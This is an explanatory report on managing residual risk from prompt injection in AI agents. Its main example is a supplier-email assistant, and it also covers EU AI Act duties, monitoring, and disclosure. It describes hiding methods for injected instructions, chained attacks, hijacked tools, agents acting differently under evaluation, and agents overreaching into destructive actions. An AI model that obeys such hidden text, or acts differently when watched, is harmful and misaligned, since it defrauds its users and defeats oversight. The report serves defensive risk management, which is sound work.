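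Under the article's other paragraphs, the provider must count risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This excludes the provider's own financial losses but includes harm to the displaced job applicant, which the employer's calculation leaves out. Hidden instructions in résumés are now well documented, so it would be hard to call them unforeseeable. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. Prompt injection qualifies because designers can reduce its effects, even if they can't eliminate it.

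Testing has to use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set beforehand. A provider that finds a miss rate of 3 per cent can't then set the limit at 3 per cent. The provider also has to review and update its risk management throughout the system's life, using data collected after release.

Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or set a numerical limit. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the term through a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and should not deploy a system whose risk it can't make acceptable. This is stricter than the break-even test above. A control that costs £3,000 a year and prevents £2,500 of harm fails the break-even test,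 but its cost is hardly grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

However, the phrase doesn't appear in Article 9, and the duty to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" could be stricter still because it doesn't mention cost. Another paragraph refers to an "appropriate balance" in applying the Act's requirements, which supports Teichmann's reading. Neither reading determines how much bias or loss of privacy is tolerable. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to develop measures and acceptable levels over time.

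These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, leaving Article 9 unchanged but postponing the date providers must start complying with it.

| Systems | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

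According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear, so companies should not plan on another extension. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so it may matter a lot whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

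### How NIST and ISO differ

NIST's voluntary framework, which the institute is now revising, leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. Organisations using it should follow existing legal or professional limits and define a reasonable tolerance where none exist. According to NIST's comparison of the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, the organisation then documents its tolerance, shows before deployment that the residual risk doesn't exceed it, and records the remaining risk for buyers and end users. NIST defines residual risk in the comparison as the sum of all unmitigated risks, so here too an organisation has to consider the total.

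ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on how organisations decide. According to Speeki, a compliance company, it doesn't prescribe an assessment method, and organisations set their criteria based on their own appetite for risk. They may use categories or numbers as long as they are consistent and keep records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* adds that an organisation must determine which controls its chosen response needs and compare them with a list in the standard. The organisation then documents why it included or left out each control, and designated managers formally approve the risk treatment plan and any residual risk they accept, according to *AI risk treatment*, a guide by the compliance company Cyberday.

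| | EU AI Act, Article 9 | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law for high-risk systems, not yet in application | Voluntary | Voluntary, with certification available |
| Harm to consider | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to people, organisations, society and the environment | AI risks, judged by the organisation's own criteria |
| Acceptable level | Not defined, but applies to each hazard and overall | Set by the organisation within any existing rules | Set by the organisation |
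| Responsibility for the decision | The provider has to meet the requirement | Executive leadership | Designated management |

A company could follow NIST or ISO carefully and still fall short of Article 9. For example, its managers could complete the process by documenting a high tolerance for unfair rejections and formally approving the result, but a regulator could still find the risk to applicants unacceptable. A system that meets Article 9 might also expose its owner to fraud losses that the Act doesn't cover.

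### Who may accept the risk, and for how long

The person who accepts a risk should have authority over whatever would bear the loss, and the power to change or stop the system. In the supplier-email example, the purchasing director could accept the risk of altered summaries and wrong priorities, because the purchasing department deals with the consequences. The finance director should decide on fraudulent payments, because they come out of the company's funds. The engineer who built the gate should supply the evidence, but neither the engineer nor a vendor should make the decision. Someone also has to be responsible for the total risk, or each director could accept a modest share without anyone having accepted the total. NIST gives responsibility for decisions about AI risk to executive leadership, which suits this role.

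A manager cannot consent to harm on behalf of people outside the company. A director can accept that the company will sometimes answer a supplier's complaint late, but the supplier has not agreed to that. The risk owner's signature only records who decided to impose the harm on outsiders. The company should therefore set a stricter limit for harm to outsiders than for harm to itself, and give the people affected a way to have mistakes corrected.

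The longer the acceptance lasts, the greater the risk. If the gate works as assumed, the chance of at least one fraudulent payment is 9.5 per cent over one year, 26 per cent over three years and 63 per cent over ten. An owner who accepts the risk "for the life of the system" may be accepting a loss that is more likely than not.

NIST tells organisations to decide how often to review their risks, and GovTech recommends periodic reassessment, but neither sets an interval. A year, the interval the payment card standard uses for reviewing compensating controls, is a sensible maximum. Many AI systems need a shorter interval because the rates behind the decision can change as soon as a vendor replaces the model. Models differed widely in the search-agent tests described earlier.

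An acceptance should therefore have an end date and lapse early if its assumptions fail. For the supplier-email assistant, those assumptions include the model version, the tools it can use, the gate's rules and the figure of 500 hostile emails a year. If the acceptance lapses and nobody renews it, the safest default is to turn off the riskiest capability, here preparing payments, until the owner decides again.

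## Monitoring the remaining risk in operation

A risk acceptance that lapses when its assumptions fail is useful only if someone notices the failure. Pre-release tests can't detect failures that arise later, because they measure one version of a system against attacks chosen in advance, and both the system and the attacks change after release.

Many organisations have no settled way to watch for such changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST, lists the obstacles found in three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants asked how to set a baseline for normal performance and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected something unusual.

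### Three separate questions

Monitoring has to show whether the control still works, whether attacks are becoming more common, and whether lower-impact effects are growing. A single count of incidents can't separate these. If the supplier-email gate refuses no payments for a month, for example, either nobody attacked or the gate has stopped working. For each of the three questions, the table lists an indicator, a person or team to watch it, and a trigger.

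| Question | Indicator | Who watches it | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gate still work? | Planted test payments to an unregistered account, and the share of payment calls that pass through the gate | The engineer who maintains the gate | One test payment goes through, or one payment call skips the gate | Turn off payments the same day and tell the finance director |
| Are attacks becoming more common? | Confirmed hostile emails, normally about 40 a month | The security team | 60 or more in a month | Recalculate the expected loss |
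| Are lower-impact effects growing? | Altered summaries among 100 flagged emails checked each month, normally about one | The purchasing director | Four or more in a month | Have staff read the original emails until someone finds the cause |

The first trigger is a single failure because the gate should never allow such a payment. The other two allow for chance. If hostile emails arrive independently and at their usual rate, a month with 60 or more would occur less than once in 200 months. But one campaign can send dozens of copies, so the security team should also record the number of distinct attacks. The third trigger would give a false alarm in about one month in 100, but it is slow to detect a real increase. Even if altered summaries became five times as common, it would go off in only 57 per cent of months.

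### What to log, and what a refused call reveals

All three indicators depend on a record of what the assistant read and did. David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. If the company kept only the summaries, an investigator couldn't tell whether a hostile email had misled the assistant or the assistant had made an ordinary mistake.

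According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 adds network logs and traces of the agent's steps. Organisations should be able to analyse these records in near real time and afterwards, and should prevent changes to them where possible. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK similarly recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

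Full logs contain personal data, and Rao and colleagues report that records are often scattered across separate systems. The supplier-email company would need to put the same session number on the email, the summary, the tool calls and the gate's decisions, or nobody could connect them later.

David C also recommends detecting and responding to failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures could reveal its early stages. This is consistent with Caville and colleagues' tests on ranked lists, in which fewer than one trial in ten succeeded on the first attempt. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on that copy, and the company would then see only the finished attack.

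A blocked call also makes any summary from the same session suspect. When the gate blocks an attempt to send a contract to a stranger, it prevents the theft, but the model has already followed the hostile text, which may also have influenced the summary, the priority and the note in the supplier's file. Staff should therefore read the original email, set the priority themselves and remove the note before it affects a later session. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise tell organisations to prioritise cases where a safeguard was triggered or a reviewer denied an action.

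Most refusals will have an innocent cause. On the earlier estimate, reviewers would refuse about 1,250 legitimate requests a year, or five a day, while attackers would attempt about ten fraudulent payments a year. Rereading the email behind each refusal would take about 21 hours a year at a minute each, which is manageable. A session without a refusal may still have been attacked, because an attacker who wants only a misleading summary doesn't need a tool call.

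### Why random checks miss rare effects

In the rating example, hostile emails alter 50 of the year's 250,000 summaries, or one in 5,000. If staff compare *n* randomly chosen summaries with the original emails, the chance that they find none of the altered ones is about

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ

The chance of finding no altered summaries falls to 5 per cent when about 15,000 summaries are checked. At a minute per check, the work would take 250 hours and cost £10,000, more than three times the £3,000 that the altered summaries cost the company. Checking 20 summaries a day is more realistic, but it would have only a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered summary in a year.

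Even 15,000 checks do not reliably show a trend. They would find an average of three altered summaries a year, or six if the true number doubled. But they would also find six or more by chance in 8 per cent of years when the true number had not changed, and they would find that many in only 55 per cent of years when it had doubled.

An AI checker could read every summary, but when real cases are rare, many of its flags would be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If one view in 1,000 is of such content and a checker wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of the views it flags are harmless.

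Altered summaries are five times rarer than that in the supplier-email example, and checkers can be much less accurate. The list-based check that Fox and colleagues tried on medical notes caught 24.6 per cent of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete ones. At those rates, it would catch about 12 of the 50 altered summaries and raise about 6,750 false alarms. It would flag 2.704 per cent of all summaries if the attacks occurred and 2.700 per cent if they did not, so the total number of flags could not be used to track the trend.

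Pinterest uses a model to give each item a risk score, and items with high scores or many views are more likely to enter the daily sample. The system then weights each result to correct for its chance of selection, so the estimate still describes all views. Every item has some chance of selection, even if it has no score.

The supplier-email company could do the same on a small scale. Suppose its software flags 5,000 emails a year for reasons such as hidden text, new bank details or a refused call, and 40 of the 50 altered summaries come from these emails. If the company checks 100 flagged emails a month, it will spend 20 hours a year and find about ten of the 40. Each one found represents about four among the flagged emails.

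The other ten altered summaries are among 245,000 unflagged emails. If staff checked another 100 of these emails at random each month, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the ten in a year. If they did find one, it would count as about 200 altered summaries and raise the estimated total from 40 to about 240.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests on language models, most kinds of failure never appeared in direct samples. Focused sampling found failures, but when it covered few of the ways a model failed, one standard method gave estimates of the failure rate that were far too low, or far too high because of a single rare case. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the items into groups before sampling, which gives some protection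 against inaccurate risk scores.

### Targeted checks and their blind spots

Apart from random sampling, a company has four main ways to look for effects that the gate doesn't stop.

| Check | What it is good at | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged items | Finding many real cases with little work | Attacks that the flagging rules don't recognise, such as a false claim in ordinary visible text |
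| Planted test emails | Showing quickly that a control has failed | New kinds of attack, and the number of real attacks |
| Repeat runs without the suspect text | Showing whether particular text changed the result | Text that nobody suspected, or that the assistant needs for its task |
| User complaints | Revealing harm that people can see, such as a late reply | Harm that the people affected don't notice |

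Google uses planted attacks on a large scale. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the defence it wants to measure. Google generates variants of newly discovered attacks for these tests and assigns each new vulnerability to an owner.

Each working day, the supplier-email company could send its assistant an email asking for a payment to an unregistered account that the company controls. If a faulty update disabled the gate, this test would reveal the fault within a day. Without a gate, fraud costs the company an average of £800 per working day, so the test would prevent most of the £200,000 the company could lose if the fault lasted a year.

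A partial decline is harder to detect. If the gate began to miss 5 per cent of harmful payments, it would still have a 36 per cent chance of stopping every payment in a varied test of 20. The tests should use an invented supplier, so that planted text doesn't end up in a real supplier's file. They should also look like normal email, since ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

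Researchers developed repeat runs mainly to detect unauthorised actions. *MELON* (2025) describes a system that runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes the same tool call, something it read probably prompted the call. The agent may make that call at different steps in the two runs, so the system stores the second run's calls and compares each call in the original run with all of them. *AgentSentry* adds runs with a cleaned version of the suspect content and doesn't let any of the replayed actions take effect.

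Both methods compare actions, so they may not detect an altered summary. *PlanGuard* (2026) explicitly excludes misleading text from its scope, on the grounds that unauthorised actions are much more likely to do irreversible damage.

Software can test an assistant's summary of an email by removing the email's hidden parts, having the assistant summarize it again, and comparing the prices, dates, bank details and priority in the two summaries. The comparison has to allow for normal variation between runs, as in a paired test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* lists four hiding methods that the security company Barracuda often saw: HTML comments, invisible text, encoded data and zero-width characters.

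Complaints are easy to collect but give a distorted picture. One NIST workshop participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or respond only when they are unhappy. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. In the supplier-email example, a supplier whose complaint goes unread will probably call, but a buyer who reads only the summary won't know that it omits a price rise.

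The invoice will eventually show the new price. If software compares each invoice with the earlier summary, the company can catch omissions that nobody reported. This check comes late but takes fairly little effort, and it works only for facts that appear on the invoice.

### Whether attacks are becoming more common

Public figures suggest that attacks are increasing, but they don't give a rate that a company can apply to its own email. Touil's *Microsoft* (2026), a news report from November, says Microsoft's Defender software caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts in email over four weeks. This count shows that attacks occur, but without the total number of emails or a count from an earlier period, it doesn't show whether they are increasing.

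In April 2026 Google reported that malicious prompt injections on the public web had risen by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages each. Most pages that matched a simple search were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection, so Google used a model and then human reviewers to narrow the results. The archives leave out most social media, and attacks on web pages may grow at a different rate from attacks by email.

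Old attacks can also inflate a count. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traced the history of 9,676 web pages that contained injections in October 2025. Of those with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65 per cent already contained an injection then. A company that scans its shared folders should therefore record when each hostile text first appeared and count only new ones as a sign of rising attacks.

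The company's own count can rise simply because its scanner has improved. To check, the security team can run the new scanner on the previous month's email and compare the two months' counts.

The type of attack matters as well as the number. Barracuda found an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the AI to add a fake priority action to its summary that changed a supplier's payment details. This attack relies on an employee to make the payment, so counting refused tool calls would not detect it. Barracuda did not say how widespread such emails were.

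### How controls wear away

A control can lose its effect without any software fault as users exempt more actions from it. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a standing permission, which lets certain commands run without asking the user each time. Some of these permissions allowed any command, and many more allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which has almost the same effect.

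The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 per cent of users had bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. These figures don't show how many of the exempted commands were dangerous. Some users may have been working in a sandbox where little could go wrong.

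The figures still show why a miss rate is not enough. A gate's miss rate covers only the calls that reach it, so the true share of harmful calls that get through is

share that bypass the gate + share that reach it × miss rate

Suppose staff exempt some suppliers from the supplier-email gate, so that 5 per cent of attempted fraudulent payments bypass it. If the gate misses 1 per cent of those it checks, the share that gets through rises from 1 to about 6 per cent, and the expected loss rises from £2,000 to £11,900 a year. If a quarter bypassed the gate, the loss would be £51,500 a year. Tests of the gate itself would show no change in either case.

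Anthropic's automated mode suspends the broadest standing permissions, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Deleting old permissions, or giving each permission an end date, would be a more lasting remedy.

An agent can also keep permissions after the reasons for granting them have gone. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an invented organisation whose agent handles purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. The organisation gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews that access only at first deployment. Later an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity. The agencies recommend logging each change in privileges and auditing them regularly.

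Human reviewers need monitoring too, because approval fatigue and loss of skill can weaken their decisions even when the gate works as designed. The company can plant requests in the review queue that should be refused and record how many the reviewers refuse.

### Grading the severity of live sessions

Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10 instead of counting incidents, which would treat a misplaced file and a leaked contract alike. The first scale measured the severity of the harm.

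| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the user's workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious damage to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates an agent's overreach from a user's own risky decision. The figures given earlier are the shares of sessions with harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with the automated check. The automated check also did better than manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

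These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and cover only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Suppose Anthropic's safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones, so the automated check would have the lower published percentage but slightly more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so the published comparison could overstate or understate the benefit of the check.

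Neither percentage includes harm that the safety systems missed. This omission probably matters most for lower-impact effects, because a system built to find dangerous actions is unlikely to flag a slightly misleading summary. A company that adopts this kind of grading should also grade a random sample of unflagged sessions and report the number of sessions in each group alongside the percentages.

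### Changes that require a new assessment

Some changes should trigger a new assessment even if every indicator looks normal, because they undermine the evidence on which the risk owner relied.

| Change | Why the old assessment may no longer hold | What to repeat for the supplier-email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version may follow different hostile texts and write different summaries | The paired test and the gate tests, including old cases |
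| Tools | Each new tool gives an attacker another possible effect | The list of routes, and tests of the new ones |
| Data sources | More outsiders may be able to reach the model | The list of routes, and tests with hostile text in the new source |
| Permissions | More calls may bypass the gate, or do more damage | The share of calls the gate checks, and the worst possible loss |
| Volume | More hostile email may arrive, and reviewers may have less time for each request | The expected loss and the review workload |

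A change of model can cause harm even without an attacker. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), describes Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. The association suspended Tessa in 2023 after a switch to generative AI led it to give harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE attributes the failure to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. It also found that few of the Irish public bodies it surveyed had monitoring designed for AI.

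Vendors can make such changes without any action by the customer. Participants in the NIST workshops had trouble keeping up with rapid releases and checking new features before they went live. The supplier-email company should ask its vendor for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It should also record the version in every session's log. If the vendor can't offer a fixed version, a daily set of planted emails can at least reveal a large change in behaviour.

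Volume changes every day, so the company needs a threshold for reassessing the risk. It could reassess when total email or the number of tool calls rises by a quarter, or when hostile emails reach the trigger of 60 a month. It also needs to keep a running total of small changes to tools and permissions, because ten minor exemptions may add up to a large one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they will tolerate. If the supplier-email assistant has too much autonomy, the company could, for example, let it draft payments but not submit them.

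## Telling risk owners, operators and users what remains

An organisation can restrict an agent in time only if the agent's risk owners, operators and users know what can still go wrong. Each group needs different information because it makes different decisions.

### What each reader needs in order to act

The risk owner has to decide whether to accept the risk, pay for another control or restrict the system. In the supplier-email example, the report might tell the finance director that the chance of a fraudulent payment in the coming year is about 10 per cent. That estimate assumes 500 hostile emails and a miss rate of 1 per cent. With 2,500 hostile emails and a miss rate of 4 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent. A director who would accept the lower risk might not accept the higher one, so the report should give both figures and the assumptions behind them.

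Operators, who run the assistant from day to day, need to know the signs of trouble and how to respond. GovTech recommends that each control specify the action, its target, who takes it and the deadline. "Monitor the gate for anomalies" is too vague to meet this standard. A usable instruction would be: "If a test payment goes through, the engineer on duty turns off payments the same day, tells the finance director, and checks every payment made since the gate last blocked a test payment."

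The buyers who read the summaries need to know what a summary can get wrong and when to check it. A miss rate is of little use to them. Comparing every summary with its email would use up the time the assistant saves, so most buyers would soon stop doing it. An instruction such as "Open the original email before you agree a price or change bank details" limits checking to cases where a mistake would be expensive.

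A customer that deploys someone else's system needs to know the conditions under which the system's controls work. According to NIST, developers often don't know how others will use their system, and deployers may not recognise that their own use creates different risks. Suppose the company licenses its assistant to another firm, whose software automatically adds bank accounts from incoming invoices to the register. A fraudster could then register an account by sending an invoice, and the gate would allow the payment even though its code was working as designed. The licence should therefore state that a person must confirm each new account, that every payment call must pass through the gate, and which model version the tests covered.

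### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of its voluntary framework that lists what organisations should achieve, asks them to document the negative residual risks that fall on end users and on "downstream acquirers", who obtain a system from someone else. It doesn't require organisations to send the document to either group. But according to the framework's chapter on risk, the purpose of documenting these risks is both to make the provider think them through and to inform end users of how the system might harm them, so a risk register kept inside the company serves only the first purpose.

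The two chapters also define residual risk differently. The chapter on risk defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, while the Core defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". On a narrow reading, the Core's definition leaves out any risk that a control has partly reduced, such as the few fraudulent payments that the gate misses. The risk chapter's definition is therefore a safer guide to what a statement should cover.

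The Core also recommends that organisations document how people may use and oversee the system's output, how far test results apply beyond the conditions the system was developed in, and which risks they cannot or will not measure. It recommends telling affected communities about incidents and errors. In the supplier-email example, those communities would include a supplier whose complaint went unread.

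Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use, written for the organisations that deploy it. Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents. The table applies some of them to a résumé screener.

| The instructions must cover | Example for a résumé screener |
|---|---|
| The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Hidden text can raise a candidate's score |
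| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | An honest candidate can lose an interview place to a manipulated résumé |
| Human oversight measures | A recruiter rescores the résumés near the cut-off after removing hidden text |
| Expected lifetime and maintenance, including software updates | The provider retests the screener after each change of model |
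| Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | The log keeps the original file and the text that the model received |

A provider can hardly meet the first two requirements without describing residual risk, although the article never uses that term. The instructions must also be concise, complete, correct and clear. Adding detail makes them more complete but less concise, so a short summary followed by fuller detail is probably the best way to achieve both.

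Article 9 places informing deployers after safer design and control measures, so a provider that could remove hidden text from résumés shouldn't merely warn recruiters about it. Article 13 takes effect on the same postponed dates as Article 9. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

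### Fixed, blocked, reduced and accepted

Many reports describe a weakness in one word, and readers often take that word to promise more than it does.

| Word | What it should mean | In the supplier-email example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The weakness no longer exists | Nothing, because the model can still follow hostile text |
| Blocked | A control stops a named effect, but the weakness remains | Payments to unregistered accounts, except those the gate misses |
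| Reduced | The effect happens less often or does less harm | Wrong priorities, if a fixed rule moves emails about overdue orders up the queue |
| Accepted | A named person has agreed to bear the risk, which is as large as before | Altered summaries |

"Mitigated" is even vaguer because it can mean blocked or reduced. All these words except "fixed" apply to effects, and one weakness can have many effects. Listing prompt injection as "blocked" is therefore wrong for this assistant, although listing payments to unregistered accounts as "blocked" is fair if the miss rate appears beside it.

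### How VEX records a weakness behind a control

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice is a machine-readable statement from a vendor or third party on whether a known weakness affects a product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), drafted by security experts and published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, allows four statuses: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". It has no status for reduced or accepted risk. The notice's author must give one status for each combination of weakness and product, and recommend action if the status is "affected". The notice must also name its author and give the dates of issue and last update, but it doesn't need an expiry date.

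CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lets a vendor call a product "not affected" by a weakness it contains, but only if built-in protection completely prevents exploitation by known methods. Attackers must be unable to subvert the protection, and users must be unable to configure or disable it. For example, a device may have a flaw in its file-sharing software and a firewall that blocks all network access to that software. If users can't change the firewall, the vendor may call the device "not affected".

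The supplier-email assistant fails this test. The gate misses some payments, staff can exempt suppliers from it, and it doesn't check summaries. VEX lets authors create their own identifiers for weaknesses, so the company could report unauthorised payments separately from altered summaries. But both would still be "affected", because the gate lets some unauthorised payments through and nothing stops altered summaries.

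CycloneDX, a format for listing software components and their weaknesses, is looser because it lets an author justify "not affected" with a control that only reduces the likelihood or impact of a weakness. The company could therefore report the assistant as "not affected" even though a fraudster might still get paid.

An example in CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Exploitability* shows how a vendor's status label can mislead customers. An invented billing application contains Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 in the US National Vulnerability Database. The vendor marks the application "not affected" because the application checks its input thoroughly, and rates the severity as low. In the same record, the vendor encourages customers to upgrade to a version with newer logging software. A customer who sorts the records by status could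 easily miss that advice.

The distinction can become even harder to see as records pass between tools. Black Duck's *CycloneDX Data Fields* explains that the company's software exports weaknesses marked "mitigated" as "not affected", with the control as the justification. In DefectDojo, a tool that collects such records, only "affected" creates an active finding. A weakness that one company considers mitigated could therefore never appear on another company's work list. The record keeps the justification, and DefectDojo uses it to separate mitigated weaknesses from false alarms, but someone has to look for it.

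Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* says the company uses the justification "inline mitigations already exist" for flaws it has patched, because scanners may not handle the status "fixed" consistently. Elsewhere, the same justification can mean that the flaw is still present and a control is mitigating it.

CISA's guidance describes a VEX status as an assertion that customers may reject. It also warns that attackers often chain weaknesses together, while each status concerns only one. In the supplier-email example, a hostile email could persuade a colleague to register a new bank account, and a later one could request a payment to that account. The gate would then be working as designed when it allowed the payment. A company that uses VEX for an AI system should choose "affected" unless it can meet CISA's conditions, and use the optional notes to describe what each control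 covers.

### Two published caveats as models

Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 7 per cent of Apollo's attacks and warns, next to the number, that this is not the miss rate on real traffic. Without that warning, readers might assume that it was.

It could also have said whether the real rate is likely to be higher or lower. The classifier missed 17 per cent of the real cases of overreach described earlier. Readers may still expect fewer misses in normal use than among the attacks, because Anthropic describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

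The same article gives the version numbers of both products in its comparison with OpenAI's Codex and notes that OpenAI has since released an update that could change the results. It also explains that the testers used their own browser connection, which left out safeguards that the companies build into theirs. Readers can therefore tell when the comparison may be out of date and which parts of the products it doesn't cover.

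The article ends by saying that the automated check does not eliminate risk and that users should still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This tells readers what to do in the few cases where their attention matters most. But the advice comes long after the opening claim that the check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Limits that change what someone should do belong near the top, because readers who stop early will otherwise miss them.

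*LivePI* states that the results of its defence test "do not make claims of general protection". The abstract limits the result to one model and to the attacks tested, but the results table gives only "0%", so anyone who copies the table omits the caveat. Writing "0 of 169 test attacks, one model, rules written for these attacks" in the table would keep the caveat with the result.

The paper is also careful with small samples. Attacks through links to code repositories succeeded in all four cases against four of the five models. The researchers call this evidence of a severe failure but warn against treating it as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in practice. A company that has seen an effect only a few times can likewise report how bad it was without estimating a rate.

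### A residual-risk statement for the supplier-email assistant

The table compares a full statement with a poor one, using the estimates from earlier sections. For this example, we assume the company's evidence for the gate is a test in which the gate stopped all 72 independent attacks.

| | Poor version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| What is blocked | The security gate blocks prompt injection. | The gate refuses email to external addresses and payments to unregistered accounts. It does not check summaries, priorities, saved notes or the text of emails to colleagues. |
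| What can still happen | Occasional quality issues. | A hostile email can alter a summary, set a wrong priority, leave a false note in a supplier's file, or make the assistant ask a colleague to register a new bank account. The gate can also fail and let out a payment or a contract. |
| How often | Attack success rate in testing: 0%. | Best estimates for the coming year: 50 altered summaries, 25 wrong priorities, a 10% chance of at least one £20,000 fraudulent payment, and a 10% chance of at least one stolen contract. |
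| How uncertain this is | Overall risk: low. | We assume 500 hostile emails and a gate that misses 1% of harmful actions. With 100 to 2,500 hostile emails, there would be 10 to 250 altered summaries and 5 to 125 wrong priorities. Our tests can't rule out a miss rate of 4%. With that rate and 2,500 hostile emails, the chance of a fraudulent payment would be 86%. |
| What we have not measured | | The effect of false notes, and how often colleagues would act on a hostile request. |
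| Who bears it | The company. | The company loses the money and the contracts. Purchasing staff correct the summaries. Suppliers wait longer when the assistant gives their emails the wrong priority. |
| What we watch | The system has 24-hour monitoring. | The engineer runs a test payment every day, the security team counts hostile emails, and the purchasing director has staff check 100 flagged summaries a month. |
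| Who accepted it | Management. | The purchasing director accepted the summaries and priorities, the finance director the payments, and the managing director the contracts and the total, on 1 December 2026. |
| When that expires | We review risks regularly. | On 30 November 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or gate rules change or hostile emails reach 60 in a month. If nobody renews the acceptance, the assistant stops preparing payments. |

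Most of the poor version could pass as true. Its first line names a type of attack, while the full version names two actions, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that hostile email no longer affects summaries. "Occasional quality issues" makes deliberate manipulation sound like ordinary error, so staff who notice that a summary left out a price rise would have no reason to tell the security team.

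The 0 per cent may be an accurate test result, but it omits the number of attacks and the effects the testers looked for. The rating "low" leaves out the assumptions behind it, so readers can't tell which new facts should change it. With the full version, a security team that counts 2,000 hostile emails in a year knows that the estimates are too low. The risk owners' copy should also give the expected yearly cost and its range.

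The poor version has no line for unmeasured effects, so readers may assume there are none. It names only the company as bearing the risk, although the suppliers also bear it and never agreed to. "24-hour monitoring" doesn't specify what would count as trouble or who would respond. An acceptance by "management" leaves staff with no named person to ask, and one with no end date can stay in force after the system that management approved is gone.

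The full version is too long for a buyer. The buyers' copy could be two sentences: "Summaries can leave out or change details, sometimes because the sender intended it. Open the original email before you agree a price, change bank details or close a complaint."

### How much to disclose

Disclosing that the gate doesn't check summaries helps buyers more than fraudsters. Fraudsters could use the information, but they have little need for it, since some already send invoices with hidden instructions to change what a summary says. Buyers are less likely to know about this limit, and they can protect themselves only if someone tells them.

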